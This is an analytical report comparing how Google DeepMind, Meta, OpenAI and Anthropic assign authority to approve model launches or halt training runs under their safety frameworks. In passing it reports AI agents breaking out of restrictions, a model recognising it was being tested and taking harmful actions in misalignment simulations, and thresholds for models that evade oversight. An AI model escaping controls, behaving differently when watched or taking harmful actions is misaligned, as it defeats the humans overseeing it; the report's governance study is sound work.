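As part of its steps to secure internal development, OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. After the evaluation, Astra models go through a period of restricted deployment before staff can use them more widely as coding agents. The evaluation adds a control over internal launches, but OpenAI did not name anyone who judges the results or can override a failure.

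The board's part in the release is unknown. OpenAI attributes the decision only to the SAG and leadership, though the Safety and Security Committee, which Zico Kolter chairs, may well have reviewed the launch. Six days after the launch, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, would join its board and the committee. The Foundation said the committee governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, including the for-profit company, but did not mention Astra.

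The US government also reviewed Astra before its release, as Altman confirmed in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Under the Trump administration's framework, which the White House does not plan to publish, officials may get access to a model for up to 30 days. Altman stressed that the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it". Because it was voluntary, officials presumably had no formal power to block the launch.

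## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind requires a governance body to approve the release of any model that reaches one of its danger thresholds, but does not identify that body. Its framework also no longer mentions putting a model's development on hold, which the first two versions did.

Google DeepMind's current framework appears to be *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), dated 17 April 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+*, reported on 23 September that it was still the newest version Google DeepMind listed. Google's October *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) uses a type of threshold that version 3.1 introduced.

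The framework has two kinds of capability threshold, one of which is the Critical Capability Level (CCL). A model reaches a CCL if it could contribute to severe harm without further safeguards. Three CCLs cover misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Two more cover AI research, one for models that have substantially sped it up and one for models that could do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities.

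A Tracked Capability Level (TCL) is lower than a CCL and covers harm that is significant but not severe. One TCL concerns the same weapons as the first CCL, and the other concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the second TCL if it understands its situation and evades basic oversight so well that Google DeepMind cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

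### Three sentences on governance

Section 4 of version 3.1, on governance, is three sentences long. In it, Google DeepMind describes its internal governance structure as "well-established and comprehensive" and writes that staff at every level have "clearly defined" responsibilities for dealing with risks. The company adds that the structure includes legal, compliance and safety reviews, with escalation procedures.

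The section mentions no council, committee, job title or named person, and it gives nobody the power to approve or stop anything. A researcher who thought a training run had become dangerous would learn from it that an escalation procedure exists, but not who would receive the concern.

Under the Frontier Safety Framework, an "appropriate governance function" decides whether a model's residual risk is acceptable. The glossary defines more than twenty terms but not this one, so the function could be a standing committee, a single executive or a different group for each kind of risk.

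The framework does not make any individual accountable either. Anthropic and OpenAI both assign final decisions to specific offices, but Google DeepMind does not. Its first framework credited seven leaders, including Demis Hassabis, then the chief executive, and Shane Legg, a co-founder, with leading the work on the document, but gave them no role in applying it. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) quoted Tom Lue, then Google DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance, but version 3.1 does not mention such a post.

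### How the hold and the councils disappeared

In May 2024, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* addressed what would happen if a model reached a warning threshold before its safeguards were ready. The company wrote that "we would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". One example of an additional protocol was a more precise warning test, so Google DeepMind could have continued training and tested more carefully instead of pausing.

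The passage had a firmer purpose, which was to ensure that models had appropriate security against theft before they reached a CCL. To do this, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. It planned to make the warning tests sensitive enough that a model would pass them before it came within one testing interval of a CCL.

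Version 1.0 had no governance section and did not name anyone who could order a hold. *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an early commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that the document "doesn't contain commitments". That criticism was a little too harsh given the passage on holds, which is still the strongest statement about stopping development in any of the four versions.

In version 2.0, which appeared in February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) weakened the hold but said more about who was in charge. If the available safeguards might not be sufficient, its response plan "may involve" putting deployment or further development on hold. Bodies "such as" the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" the Google Trust & Compliance Council would review and approve the plan. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually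 means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.)

These two passages are the closest Google DeepMind has come to identifying who could halt development. A hold would be part of a response plan, and the councils approved response plans. But "such as" allowed the company to use another body, and "and/or" left open whether a single council could block a plan. The text also did not let the councils order a hold on their own initiative, without a plan to approve.

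How much power the AGI Safety Council had is also unclear. Two months later, in a post on its approach to AGI, Google DeepMind (2025) described the council, led by Legg, as analysing risks and "making recommendations on safety measures", which sounds more like an advisory role than a decision-making one.

Google DeepMind removed both passages from its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), published that September. The company still promised to draw up a response plan when a model reached a warning threshold, but it no longer mentioned a hold or anyone who had to approve the plan. It did not explain the deletions. The announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), said the new version expanded the risk areas and refined the risk assessment process. Version 3.1 had a new governance section but restored neither passage.

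| | 1.0, May 2024 | 2.0, February 2025 | 3.0, September 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Putting development on hold | "Would" do so, or add other protocols | A response plan "may involve" it | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Who approves the response plan | Not stated | Bodies "such as" three named councils | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who approves the safety case | Not stated | "Appropriate corporate governance body" | "Appropriate governance function" | "Appropriate governance function" |
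| Deployments that need this approval | Not stated | General availability | External, and some large-scale internal | External, and some high-risk internal |

Version 3.0 also introduced a list of conditions under which further development poses an acceptable risk, and Google DeepMind may have deleted the hold because it thought the list made a separate statement about holds unnecessary. The list doesn't explain why the framework no longer names the councils, which may still exist and do the same work.

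### Who approves a release

Once a model reaches a threshold, staff develop safeguards, test them and write an assessment of the residual risk. If the threshold is a CCL, they add a safety case, which Google DeepMind defines as "an assessable argument" showing how the severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. For a model that could help with cyberattacks, the argument might be that the model refuses dangerous requests and resists jailbreaks reliably enough that attackers are unlikely to get what they want. Staff can also take into account how many people will have access, how often such misuse has happened before, and what rival models already offer.

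An external deployment can take place "only after" the governance function has found the residual risk, and any safety case, acceptable, which gives the function a veto over releases. Google DeepMind does not explain whether the function's approval is enough for a launch or whether a senior executive can overrule its refusal. After a release, staff must send the function any material update to the safety case, but the model can apparently stay in use during the review.

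In version 2.0, the requirement applied only to general availability. Version 3.0 extended it to all external deployments and, for models at an AI research threshold, to large-scale internal deployments. Version 3.1 replaced "large scale" with "high-risk", meaning staff use that could enable a severe threat, such as building internal security infrastructure or automating AI research. This is an improvement because a few engineers can do a lot of damage with a model that has access to the right systems.

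A model that has reached only a misuse threshold still needs no such approval for internal use. Google DeepMind considers its ordinary controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, sufficient against misuse by its own staff.

A model reaches the threshold for accelerating AI research when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" with substantial results, so the company cannot identify such a model until staff have used it for that work. In version 2.0, the threshold also covered models that could have this effect but had not yet had it. The stealth threshold may close some of this gap, because it triggers the same approval for high-risk internal use and a model could reach it earlier.

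It matters whether the people who approve a safety case are independent of those who wrote it. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues warn that developers who write their own cases are prone to confirmation bias and have conflicting incentives. They reviewed Google DeepMind's public case that a model was incapable of scheming, or covertly working against its developers, and found substantive new problems that affected the scope of the argument. Version 3.1 of the framework does not require outside review of a safety case or bar the people who wrote it from helping to approve it.

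### The exemption for trusted testers

Google DeepMind normally assesses a new frontier model against all its thresholds before anyone outside Google can use it. A footnote in version 3.1 makes an exception for low-risk external deployments, which are small, private releases to particular groups, such as a few trusted testers. The company may skip the assessment for these releases if the governance function determines that the residual risk is acceptable "even if the model has reached" a threshold.

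The wording is awkward but is best read as requiring the function to assume the worst about a model that nobody has fully assessed. On that reading, the exemption removes a set of tests but not the need for approval. A good reason to allow this is that outside testers often find dangers the developer has missed, and they are more useful if they start early. But the function must judge with less evidence than usual, and Google DeepMind sets no limit on the number of testers.

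On 30 September 2026, Google announced that it would give only a limited release to Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, and not offer it to the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It is unclear whether Google used the exemption. The safety report Google published in October includes assessments of Argon against the CCLs for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, so the company did not skip the assessments altogether, but it could still have given some testers access before completing them.

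### What the acceptance rules mean for a training run

Section 1.3.5 of version 3.1 sets out when a model's risk is acceptable "for further development or deployment". The risk is acceptable for both if the model is below every threshold. For other models, Google DeepMind applies one condition to deployment safeguards, such as usage monitoring and training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and another to the security of the weights.

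| Threshold reached | Deployment safeguards must be adequate for | Security must be adequate for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse (CCL or TCL) | External deployment | Any deployment and further development |
| AI research (CCL) | External and high-risk internal deployment | Any deployment and further development |
| Stealth and situational awareness (TCL) | External and high-risk internal deployment | Any deployment and further development |

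Suppose tests show that a model still in training has reached the Critical Capability Level (CCL) for cyberattacks. Training could continue even if the model had no filters against misuse, because the rule on deployment safeguards does not apply to further development.

For this threshold, Google DeepMind recommends a security standard called Security Level 2+, which includes measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. If the model's weights lack that protection, the company can still "otherwise assess" that their security is adequate, for instance because it matches the security of other models with similar capabilities. If the company cannot conclude that either, the model fails the condition for further development.

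Google DeepMind implies that training should stop but does not state this. It lists only the circumstances in which continuing is acceptable. It also writes that "we" assess the security, without specifying who. The governance function's approval covers only deployments, so the text does not require any particular person or body to approve continuing a run.

Anthropic's first policy treated training and release differently. That makes sense for misuse risks, because outsiders can steal a model during training but cannot yet ask it for help.

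The reasoning is weaker for a model that might misbehave on its own. Some of the OpenAI agents that broke out of their restrictions in 2026 were in training at the time. Under Google DeepMind's rules, a model that has reached the stealth threshold needs adequate safeguards before staff can use it to automate research, but not before its training continues. The company writes that it applies safety measures during training, and it may well monitor its runs closely, but it hasn't made this a condition for continuing a run.

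The tests may also come too late to interrupt a training run. Version 3.1 requires a full assessment only before the first external deployment. Google DeepMind compares later versions of a model with the last one it assessed, using checkpoints taken "upon the completion of a post-training run" (post-training is the stage after pretraining). Version 3.0 also mentioned the end of pretraining as a possible time for such tests. Google DeepMind now writes that it manages risk "as appropriate, throughout the model development process", which permits but does not require tests in the middle of a run.

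If a test shows that a model is approaching a CCL, Google DeepMind will analyse the risk and prepare a response plan. The plan may include changing the warning threshold if the company judges that the model is still far from the CCL and the risks are acceptable. The company may also wait until a model reaches a threshold before choosing specific safeguards, whereas version 1.0 aimed to have the security ready by then. Meanwhile, training continues unless somebody intervenes. Executives at Google or Google DeepMind can presumably intervene under their ordinary authority, but the framework gives them no power to do so.

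### The Launch Review forum and the AGI Futures Council

Outside the framework, in its *Progress Report* (2026) on responsible AI, published in February, Google wrote that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases". Other forums and expert reviews deal with the applications that Google builds on those models.

The Launch Review forum is probably the "appropriate governance function" for most external releases. However, Google does not make this connection, and the report came out two months before version 3.1. If so, the forum fills the largest gap in the framework's account of launch authority, because it is a specific body that can approve releases. Google does not say who sits on the forum, who chairs it, whether one member can block a release or who can overturn its decisions.

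The forum might also approve high-risk internal deployments, since the framework's glossary describes these as "model releases restricted to Google employees". But Google mentions the forum only in connection with launches and gives it no role in training. A body that meets to consider a finished model would have no obvious occasion to review a training run in progress.

The second body, the AGI Futures Council, is more senior. Its members come from Google's top management and the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. They give "perspectives and recommendations" to the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI, including priorities for technical safety and security. The council can therefore raise safety concerns with directors, who could act on them. But Google describes it as an adviser on long-term questions, not as a body that decides whether to launch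 a particular model or stop a training run.

The framework gives Alphabet's board no role in decisions about particular models. OpenAI's board has a written power to reverse a decision, and Anthropic's board must approve some Risk Reports. To intervene, Alphabet's directors would have to rely on their general authority over the company's management.

### Is it enough to refer to a "function"?

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI, an AI governance research group, considers the new version an improvement overall. It welcomes the TCLs, the stronger security standard and Google DeepMind's decision to keep its rules in one document, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate documents for legal compliance. But it calls the governance section thin because it does not specify who makes each decision, who could stop a release, how escalation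 works or how the company settles disputes between its teams. It also finds that outsiders have few ways to hold the company to account.

These criticisms are right about the text, but they don't show that Google's internal procedures are equally vague. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in February 2025 that it had built the framework into its safety and governance processes for evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0. A company of Google's size could hardly launch products without detailed rules about who approves what.

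A framework can also reasonably refer to functions instead of people, because a large company may need different experts to judge biological and cyber risks, and its staff change jobs often. In August 2026, Hassabis moved to what The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) described as a strategic chairman role. Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, became the division's senior vice president. A framework that named Hassabis as the person in charge would have needed amending within four months of publication.

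This is a good reason to leave out personal names, but not the name of the function. Anthropic names an office, the Responsible Scaling Officer, and didn't have to rename it when the holder changed in 2024. Microsoft also identifies the officers who decide on launches by their role. Google DeepMind listed three councils in version 2.0 of its framework. It could name the Launch Review forum in the framework and still change the forum's members at any time.

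Version 3.1 does not identify the governance function, an omission that matters most when the company reorganises. In late August, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of roughly 90 people from Google DeepMind to its global affairs organisation, closer to its lobbying and public policy work. Some staff worried that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks in new models. Because of the omission, outsiders cannot tell whether any of these people help to approve releases, or whether the move changed whom they answer to.

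## Meta's frameworks of 2025 and 2026

In April 2026, Meta dropped its promise to stop developing a model whose critical risk it could not mitigate, and replaced it with conditions for continuing. The revision also gave the titles of the two executives who decide on launches, whereas the earlier text had mentioned only "a leadership team".

Meta (2025) published version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025. Version 2, renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is dated 7 April 2026. It appears to be the latest version, since Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) still cited it in July. Version 1.1 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Version 2 added loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system.

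### Plan, evaluate and mitigate, decide

In Meta's 2025 process, staff first set out a model's expected abilities, intended uses and computing needs, and picked comparable models to measure it against. In workshops, experts devised threat scenarios, each describing an essential part of the route to a catastrophe. In one scenario, a small group with low or moderate skills becomes able to carry out complex chemical or biological work.

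In the second stage, staff tested a first checkpoint for the abilities the scenarios required. If the model lacked them, training continued. If it had them, staff ran further tests, which might include a trial with human participants like the one Anthropic ran for Opus 4. Because the first test came early, staff could get a bad result while there was still time to halt training. In version 2, Meta no longer commits to testing the first checkpoint, though it says it monitors performance throughout development.

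In the last stage, research or product teams reviewed the residual risk, with other specialists as needed. A leadership team then asked for more testing, required more safeguards or approved the release. Meta did not say who sat on this team or how it reached a decision. "Senior-level decision-makers" also had to approve the final judgment of how much a model would help an attacker, but it is unclear whether they were the same people as the leadership team.

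Meta sorted models into three risk levels. A moderate-risk model would not help significantly with any threat scenario. A high-risk model would help significantly, but not enough to make the scenario possible. A model was a critical risk if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur without that particular model, and if Meta could not mitigate the risk in the deployment it had planned.

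| Risk level | Version 1.1, February 2025 | Version 2, April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate | Release | Deploy |
| High | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | Deploy only once safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Stop development | Deploy on the same condition; continue development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" |

The change for critical-risk models is larger than the change for high-risk models, which is smaller than it looks. In 2025, Meta already intended to apply safeguards to a high-risk model until the risk was moderate, and it could presumably have released the model after that.

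### The promise to stop development

In version 1.1, Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical level and the risk could not be mitigated, "we will stop development". This commitment was about as firm as OpenAI's halt rule and firmer than anything in Google DeepMind's frameworks.

Meta also promised to pause development if a model appeared to enable a threat scenario, and to investigate whether other barriers still stood in the way of a catastrophe. For example, if a model could guide a small group through the laboratory work for a known weapon but the group still had no way of spreading it, Meta would add that missing step to its framework as a new scenario and reassess the model, which could drop to the high level. If Meta found no such barrier, it would not develop the model further until it had "identified" adequate safeguards. Read literally, this let work resume before the safeguards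 were in place, which is also a weakness of OpenAI's rule. Meta did not specify who would order or end the pause.

Version 2 drops the promise by removing the words "stop development" from the sentence that contained it. That sentence now commits Meta only to the measures in the framework's table of risk levels, where the heading "Develop with Mitigations" has replaced the instruction to stop. Meta recorded the change in a log at the back of the document but did not mention it in its announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which said that the update "strengthens how we make deployment decisions".

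Meta words the replacement in two ways. According to the table, it will continue developing a critical-risk model only if catastrophic risks are within "acceptable levels", which leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever applies the phrase. Under the stricter explanation after the table, Meta will continue only if it has finished its risk assessments and has implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

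The stricter wording implies that development must otherwise stop, and identifying a safeguard is no longer enough, as it was under version 1.1. Version 2 also counts more models as critical, because it now includes any model that could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario while Meta is still developing it, for instance because someone might steal the weights or the model might act on its own. The 2025 scenarios all concerned people misusing a model.

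But Meta no longer promises to pause while it investigates a worrying result. The new condition applies once Meta has assessed a model as critical, so training can presumably continue until then. As with Google DeepMind, readers have to infer the duty to stop from a rule about when work may continue.

One passage nearly restores the requirement to stop. Meta writes that the security such a model needs, including tight limits on who can access its weights, is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because developers need broader access. Under those limits, hardly anyone could continue training the model. However, Meta requires this security only as far as it is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", a qualification that was already in version 1.1. An executive could easily decide that a control that halts a major project is not commercially practicable.

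### The two executives in version 2

Under version 2, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk assign each model a risk level based on tests of the model without its safeguards. One or both of them also oversee the tighter access controls for a critical-risk model. Because those controls could stop development, overseeing them is the closest Meta comes to giving anyone the authority to halt it.

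The rules for a launch are less consistent. Once staff have added safeguards and assessed the residual risk, the chief AI officer "or" the director decides whether to request more testing, require more safeguards or approve deployment. This suggests the director could approve a launch alone. But in a later passage on accountability, Meta says deployment requires the chief AI officer's approval.

The two passages are consistent if either executive can send a model back for more work but only the chief AI officer can approve its launch. Meta does not say whether the chief AI officer could launch a model that the director had sent back, but he probably could, because he supervises the director.

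In July, Fortune (2026) identified Alexandr Wang as Meta's chief AI officer and reported that he and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had rebuilt the company's AI team from scratch. The person who approves a launch therefore also leads model development. Anthropic and OpenAI have a similar conflict of interest, but Meta has neither a second signatory, as Anthropic does, nor a written power for the board to reverse a launch, as OpenAI does.

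#### "Senior decision-makers", the chief executive and the board

Both versions refer to a centralised review that keeps "senior decision-makers" involved throughout a model's life. Meta did not identify them in version 1.1. In the change log for version 2, it calls the chief AI officer and the director "responsible decision-makers", so they are presumably part of the group, but Meta does not say whether it includes anyone else. The review is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because Meta says only that findings "might prompt discussions" there and does not require a worrying test result to reach it.

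Neither version gives the chief executive a role. Zuckerberg can presumably overrule Wang in either direction under his ordinary authority, but Meta does not promise to record it if he does. In version 2, the board of directors "provides oversight" of product and regulatory compliance. The board has no stated power to approve a launch, stop a training run or reverse a decision, and Meta does not promise to tell it about decisions before they take effect.

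Meta has two other internal checks. Every new launch across the company must go through a risk review and show that its risks are sufficiently mitigated. This review could in effect block a launch, but Meta does not specify who runs it or whether an executive can override it. A separate governance function periodically examines how the company manages risk. These examinations are more likely to improve later decisions than to change one in progress.

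Meta is also developing a procedure for staff to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wish. The reports will go to the governance function, the chief AI officer and the director, even when a complaint is about one of those two executives. Anthropic, by contrast, sends complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer to at least one board member as well.

One rule in version 2 can delay a launch without anyone deciding to. Meta gives each model a set of simple hacking challenges, with ten tries at each. If the model's success rate reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it as high-risk and postpones the planned deployment until staff have run harder, more realistic tests. Meta has no similar rule for pausing training during tests.

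### What the Muse reports recorded

In version 2, Meta promises to publish a preparedness report for each closed or open release of a frontier model. The report should give the reasons for the decision and describe the internal process that led to the recommendation to deploy. The first was the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026. Muse Spark powers Meta AI, the company's assistant.

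Meta rated Muse Spark as high-risk because it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would contribute to a chemical or biological threat scenario. It concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower. The deployed system refused 98% of dangerous requests in one biology test, above the 80% that Meta gives in version 2 as an example of an acceptable result.

In simulated tasks designed to reveal misaligned behaviour, Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7% of the time, just under the illustrative limit of 50% in version 2. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on the same test. Meta noted that Meta AI did not yet let the model take such actions. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Muse Spark recognised that it was being tested more often than any model it had examined before, so its good behaviour in some tests may have been partly a response to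 being tested. Meta found evidence that this awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which had informed the launch decision.

According to the report's governance section, the chief AI officer and the director were the "key decision-makers" for the risk ratings. They consulted legal, policy, risk and compliance staff, and the review ended in "sign-off" on the ratings. Approving the launch is a separate decision under version 2. Wang presumably made it, but Meta does not name the approver, give a date for the approval or say whether the director agreed.

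Meta announced version 2 on 8 April in the same post as its safety work on Muse Spark. Under version 1.1, the instruction for a high-risk model was "Do not release". Meta could probably have released Muse Spark under that rule by first reducing the risk to moderate, so the timing doesn't prove that it rewrote the rule for this model. However, the change removed an awkward instruction just before Meta had to report a high rating.

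The next two reports said less about who decided:

| Model and date of report | Risk before safeguards | What the governance section says about who decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Spark, 28 April | High for chemical and biological weapons | The two executives were the key decision-makers for the risk ratings |
| Muse Spark Contemplating, 3 June | High for chemical and biological weapons | Oversight by decision-makers "such as" the two executives |
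| Muse Spark 1.1, 9 July | High for chemical and biological weapons; possibly high for cyberattacks | No person or office |

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a version of Muse Spark that reasons for longer, uses the words "such as", so there may be other people it does not identify. For Muse Spark 1.1, Meta mentions only "oversight and decision-making processes". Yet this was the riskiest of the three releases, because the model was better at hacking and Meta offered it to outside developers, who could connect it to their own tools. OpenAI's account of the Astra launch was also brief, but it attributed the final decision to the company's leadership.

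Before making the final launch decisions, Meta gave early checkpoints of Muse Spark to a small percentage of its users and let a few outsiders try version 1.1. Version 2 of the framework calls this kind of early access a controlled deployment, and requires a preliminary assessment first if the model is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than earlier ones. Meta does not make clear whether the chief AI officer must also approve controlled deployments.

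### Releasing the weights

Launch authority matters more when a company releases a model's weights, as Meta has often done, because the company can withdraw a model from its own servers but cannot recall downloaded weights. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. The power to reverse a launch decision is therefore of little use after release.

In version 1.1, Meta treated open release mainly as a benefit. It planned to keep releasing models openly, partly so that outside experts could check its risk assessments. It also promised to test whether the risk would stay within Meta's limits under the planned type of release, accounting for tools that attackers might add. It did not require higher approval for an open release than for any other.

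Meta made the testing more demanding in version 2. Before releasing weights, staff must train the model further on dangerous subjects to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it. They must also assess how well the safeguards work against attackers who can retrain the model. Meta's description of sharing weights is also more cautious than before, saying it will do so "consistent with the processes set out in this Framework".

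The approval process is still the same for every kind of release. An open release does not need a second signature, a waiting period or a board vote, even though it is the only kind Meta cannot undo. If Meta releases the weights of a previously closed model, it must "promptly" update the preparedness report, but it does not promise to publish the update before the release.

Switching to an open release would also require new evidence. Meta did not test what would happen if someone maliciously retrained Muse Spark or Muse Spark Contemplating, because users had no access to the weights. This was reasonable for a closed release, but the published risk ratings would not justify an open one.

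Meta released the weights of a smaller model in August 2026. A repost of its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates the model as moderate or lower risk in all three areas, but marks the ratings for cyberattacks and loss of control as "inferred". It is unclear whether Meta or the person who reposted the card added that word. If Meta did, it may have based those two ratings on results from other models, even though it could not reverse the release.

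Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the company's most capable models on 12 October, initially through its developer service and its coding product. Constantin (2026) reported that day, in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, that Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights. Publishing them may be a larger decision than the initial launch, and under version 2 the chief AI officer could approve it without a board vote.

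## Who could stop one training run under each text

In this hypothetical case, a company is 60% of the way through a reinforcement learning run on a model it plans to launch in six weeks. This evening, staff test a checkpoint, and the result suggests the model has crossed the company's most serious threshold for biological weapons. The head of evaluations wants to stop the run tonight.

The table applies four texts to this case: version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and version 2 of Meta's framework. All four cover biological weapons. A hacking result would be harder to compare because Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Numbers in brackets refer to sections of each text, and "not stated" describes only the published wording.

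| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must staff test the model at this point? | Not stated | Only if forecasts suggest a severe risk during development (3.2) | No; the first full assessment is due before external deployment (1.3.2) | Staff monitor performance throughout, but no test is due at 60% (2.1.2) |
| Whom must they tell? | Not stated | The Safety Advisory Group, if the framework covers this checkpoint (3.2, 3.3) | Not stated; unnamed "escalation procedures" exist (4.1) | The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk, who rate the model (2.1.2) |
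| Who may stop the run? | The Responsible Scaling Officer, if continuing is a "relevant" development decision (4) | The chief executive or a designee; the board (Appendix B) | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who must stop it? | Not stated; no duty to stop in this case (Appendix A) | Not stated, though OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model (2.2) | Not stated; a duty is implied if security is inadequate (1.3.5) | Not stated; a duty is implied once the model is rated critical (3.3) |
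| Who may restart it? | Not stated | Not stated; probably the chief executive or a designee (Appendix B) | Not stated | Not stated, though there are conditions for continuing (3.3) |
| Who outside management learns of it? | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, at its next regular briefing (4) | The board's safety committee, if it asks (Appendix B) | Possibly governments (5.2) | Possibly governments, if staff use the model internally (2.2.2) |

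### What the head of evaluations could do tonight

None of the four texts gives a head of evaluations the power to stop anything, so this person has to persuade someone else to do it. Which argument is most likely to work depends on the company.

At Anthropic, the person to ask for a halt is the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who would have to rely mostly on personal judgment. When a model crosses the threshold for new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon, but not to stop training. It firmly promises to delay development only for models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and only in certain competitive situations.

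OpenAI has the strongest rule for this case, because it must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. But a test result that "suggests" the model has crossed the threshold is not yet a formal finding. The head of evaluations could ask the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) for an urgent review, and the group might then ask for more research. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards as soon as a model appears likely to cross a threshold, but it does not promise to stop training before a formal finding. Its 30-minute stop rule would not apply, because a worrying test score is not a security alert.

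At Google DeepMind, a head of evaluations who wanted to stop a training run would do better to argue that the weights could be stolen than that the model has no filters against misuse. The company does not require those filters for further development, but its own conditions for continuing would no longer hold if the head of evaluations could show that security was too weak for a model this dangerous. The framework does not identify the person whom the head of evaluations would need to tell.

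At Meta, only a critical rating puts conditions on further training. For biological weapons, that rating depends partly on whether a model could contribute to a threat scenario before full deployment, for instance through theft of the weights or internal use. The head of evaluations would therefore need to explain how the unfinished model could cause harm before it is fully deployed.

All four companies make it easier to hold back the launch in six weeks than to stop the training run tonight, but the last 40% of the run will probably be finished by then.

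### If the chief executive disagrees

If OpenAI's chief executive hears the evidence and wants training to continue, it continues unless the board overrules the decision, because the SAG only makes recommendations. However, nobody has to tell the directors about the dispute.

At Anthropic, the outcome depends on whether the chief executive accepts that continuing the run is a "relevant" decision that needs the RSO's approval.

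Neither Google DeepMind nor Meta gives its chief executive a written role. At Meta, the more important disagreement would be between the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk, who assign the rating together. Meta does not say which rating applies if the director thinks a model is critical and the chief AI officer thinks it is only high. The chief AI officer supervises the director and would probably prevail, in which case the limits on development would not take effect. A dispute at Google DeepMind would presumably go through the company's unpublished escalation procedures.

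None of the four texts contains a rule that pauses a training run until the people in charge agree. Training therefore continues during a deadlock, and those who want it to continue don't have to persuade the others.

If instead the chief executive wanted to stop and the advisers thought the result was a false alarm, the run would almost certainly stop at all four companies. A chief executive can order a halt under ordinary management authority, so formal rules matter most when a subordinate wants to stop.

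### If nobody can reach the chief executive

If the chief executive is on a long flight, the RSO can still approve development decisions under Anthropic's policy, because that is the RSO's own duty. However, the policy names no deputy for the RSO, so it is unclear who would decide if both were unavailable.

OpenAI allows the chief executive to designate someone else to make final decisions. That solves the problem if the designation is already in place and staff know about it, but the framework doesn't require either. In an urgent case, the SAG's chair should coordinate with leadership, but this helps little if the person on the plane is the one who has to decide. Leadership can act without the SAG, but the framework gives the SAG no power to act alone, even temporarily or to reduce risk.

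Under Meta's framework, the chief executive's absence makes no formal difference. The chief AI officer "and/or" the director oversees the tighter access controls for a critical-risk model, so either could act if the other were away. But both are responsible for assigning the risk rating, so the absence of one could delay the rating that triggers those controls. Google DeepMind's framework names no individual who has to be available, so the effect of an absence cannot be determined from it.

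A simple rule could cover this situation. For example, a company could let the most senior safety officer on duty pause a run for 12 hours and require the chief executive's agreement to extend the pause. That would limit how long a false alarm could interrupt training, while giving someone on a flight time to land.

### If the model is only for internal use

The checks are weaker when no launch is planned, more so at some companies than at others. OpenAI's rule is the least affected, because it applies to a Critical model whether or not the company plans to release it.

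The change matters a great deal at Google DeepMind because a model that never leaves the company might not get a full assessment. The company's requirement to secure the weights adequately still applies, but only once somebody has found that the model crossed a threshold.

At Anthropic, the RSO would still have power over development decisions, but outsiders might never learn the result. The company's Risk Reports must cover an internal model only if the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. A finding about biological weapons does not meet that condition by itself, although a model this capable might well qualify for other reasons.

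Meta's conditions for critical-risk models still apply, and its definition of critical risk explicitly includes harm from internal use. Meta would not have to publish a preparedness report, which it promises only for releases. It promises to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use regularly and to give the relevant authorities a summary "as appropriate". It also promises faster updates if dangerous capabilities increase unusually quickly. The authorities might therefore learn of a model that the public did not know about, but probably not on the night of the test.

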